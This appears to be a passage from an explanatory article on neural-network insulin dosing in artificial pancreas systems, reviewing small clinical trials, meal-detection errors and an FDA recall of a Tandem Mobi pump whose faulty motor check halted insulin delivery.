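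The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes the first clinical trial of the neural network. Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes used the network and the original controller for 20 hours each at a hotel. Their glucose was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original. The network needed one-sixth as much computing. According to the review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, glucose was too low 1.9% of the time with the network and 1.8% with the original.

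The trial shows that the network can control glucose about as well as the original under supervision, but the trial was far too small to rule out rare failures. At one decision every five minutes, the network made about 3,600 decisions. If it made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,200 decisions on average, the trial would have about a 5% chance of recording none. At that rate, a person using it at home would face one about every four days. The simulations cover far more situations, so the case for safety depends heavily on how realistic they are.

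A later version needs only 11 kilobytes of storage. In a pilot study, *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), six adults used it at home for a week and their usual treatment for another week. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that 99% of the network's small automatic doses were within about 0.03 units of the original controller's, and that the two did not differ when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. The loop can correct an error that small at the next reading. Larger errors, or small ones that repeatedly go in the same direction, matter more for safety.

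With this version, the six participants' average glucose was 161 mg/dL, compared with 168 under their usual treatment. When they did not announce meals, their glucose was in the target range 67.7% of the time. Six people is too few to establish that the system is better than a commercial one. A home trial of the system with and without meal announcements was enrolling participants in February 2026, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AIDANET At Home Study*.

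Developers can also use a neural network to supply information that the controller lacks. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, tested one that detects meals and recommends insulin for them. It detected 83.3% of meals, after an average of 26 minutes, but about one in six of its detections was false. In a closed loop, a false detection could lead the pump to give insulin for a meal that nobody ate. The system could ask the user to confirm each meal, but that would restore some of the work that automation was meant to remove. Without confirmation, protection has to come from a limit on the extra dose and from later readings that show glucose falling.

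### When the fallback causes the harm

Automatic control stops fairly often in ordinary use. In the 36-person trial of automatic delivery, the system operated 90.2% of the time, which leaves more than two hours a day without it. What the device does in those hours is therefore important to its safety.

FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025) describes a fallback that failed patients. The Tandem Mobi insulin pump has a motor that vibrates to alert the user, in addition to its audible alarms. The pump's software regularly checks the electric current through this motor, and some versions could wrongly identify a working motor as failed. The pump then displayed "Malfunction 12" and stopped delivering insulin.

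The pump also stopped communicating with the glucose sensor and the phone app, so users lost their live glucose readings when they most needed them. By 4 November 2025, the manufacturer had reported four serious injuries and no deaths. The FDA put the recall in its most serious category. Users could keep their pumps but had to update the software, and the manufacturer told them to have another way of taking insulin ready.

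A fault in software that monitored an alert caused the injuries. The doses were calculated correctly, so a physician could have approved every one without preventing the injuries, and testing only the dosing algorithm would have missed the fault.

Checking the vibration motor is sensible, since a user who can't feel an alert may miss an emergency. But stopping insulin was a dangerous response to losing one of two kinds of alert. If the rest of the pump was working, it could have sounded the audible alarm and kept delivering insulin at a preset rate until the user switched to another method. Stopping is safer when the fault could cause an overdose. Manufacturers therefore need to choose a fallback for each kind of fault, and test what happens if the device detects a fault that isn't there.
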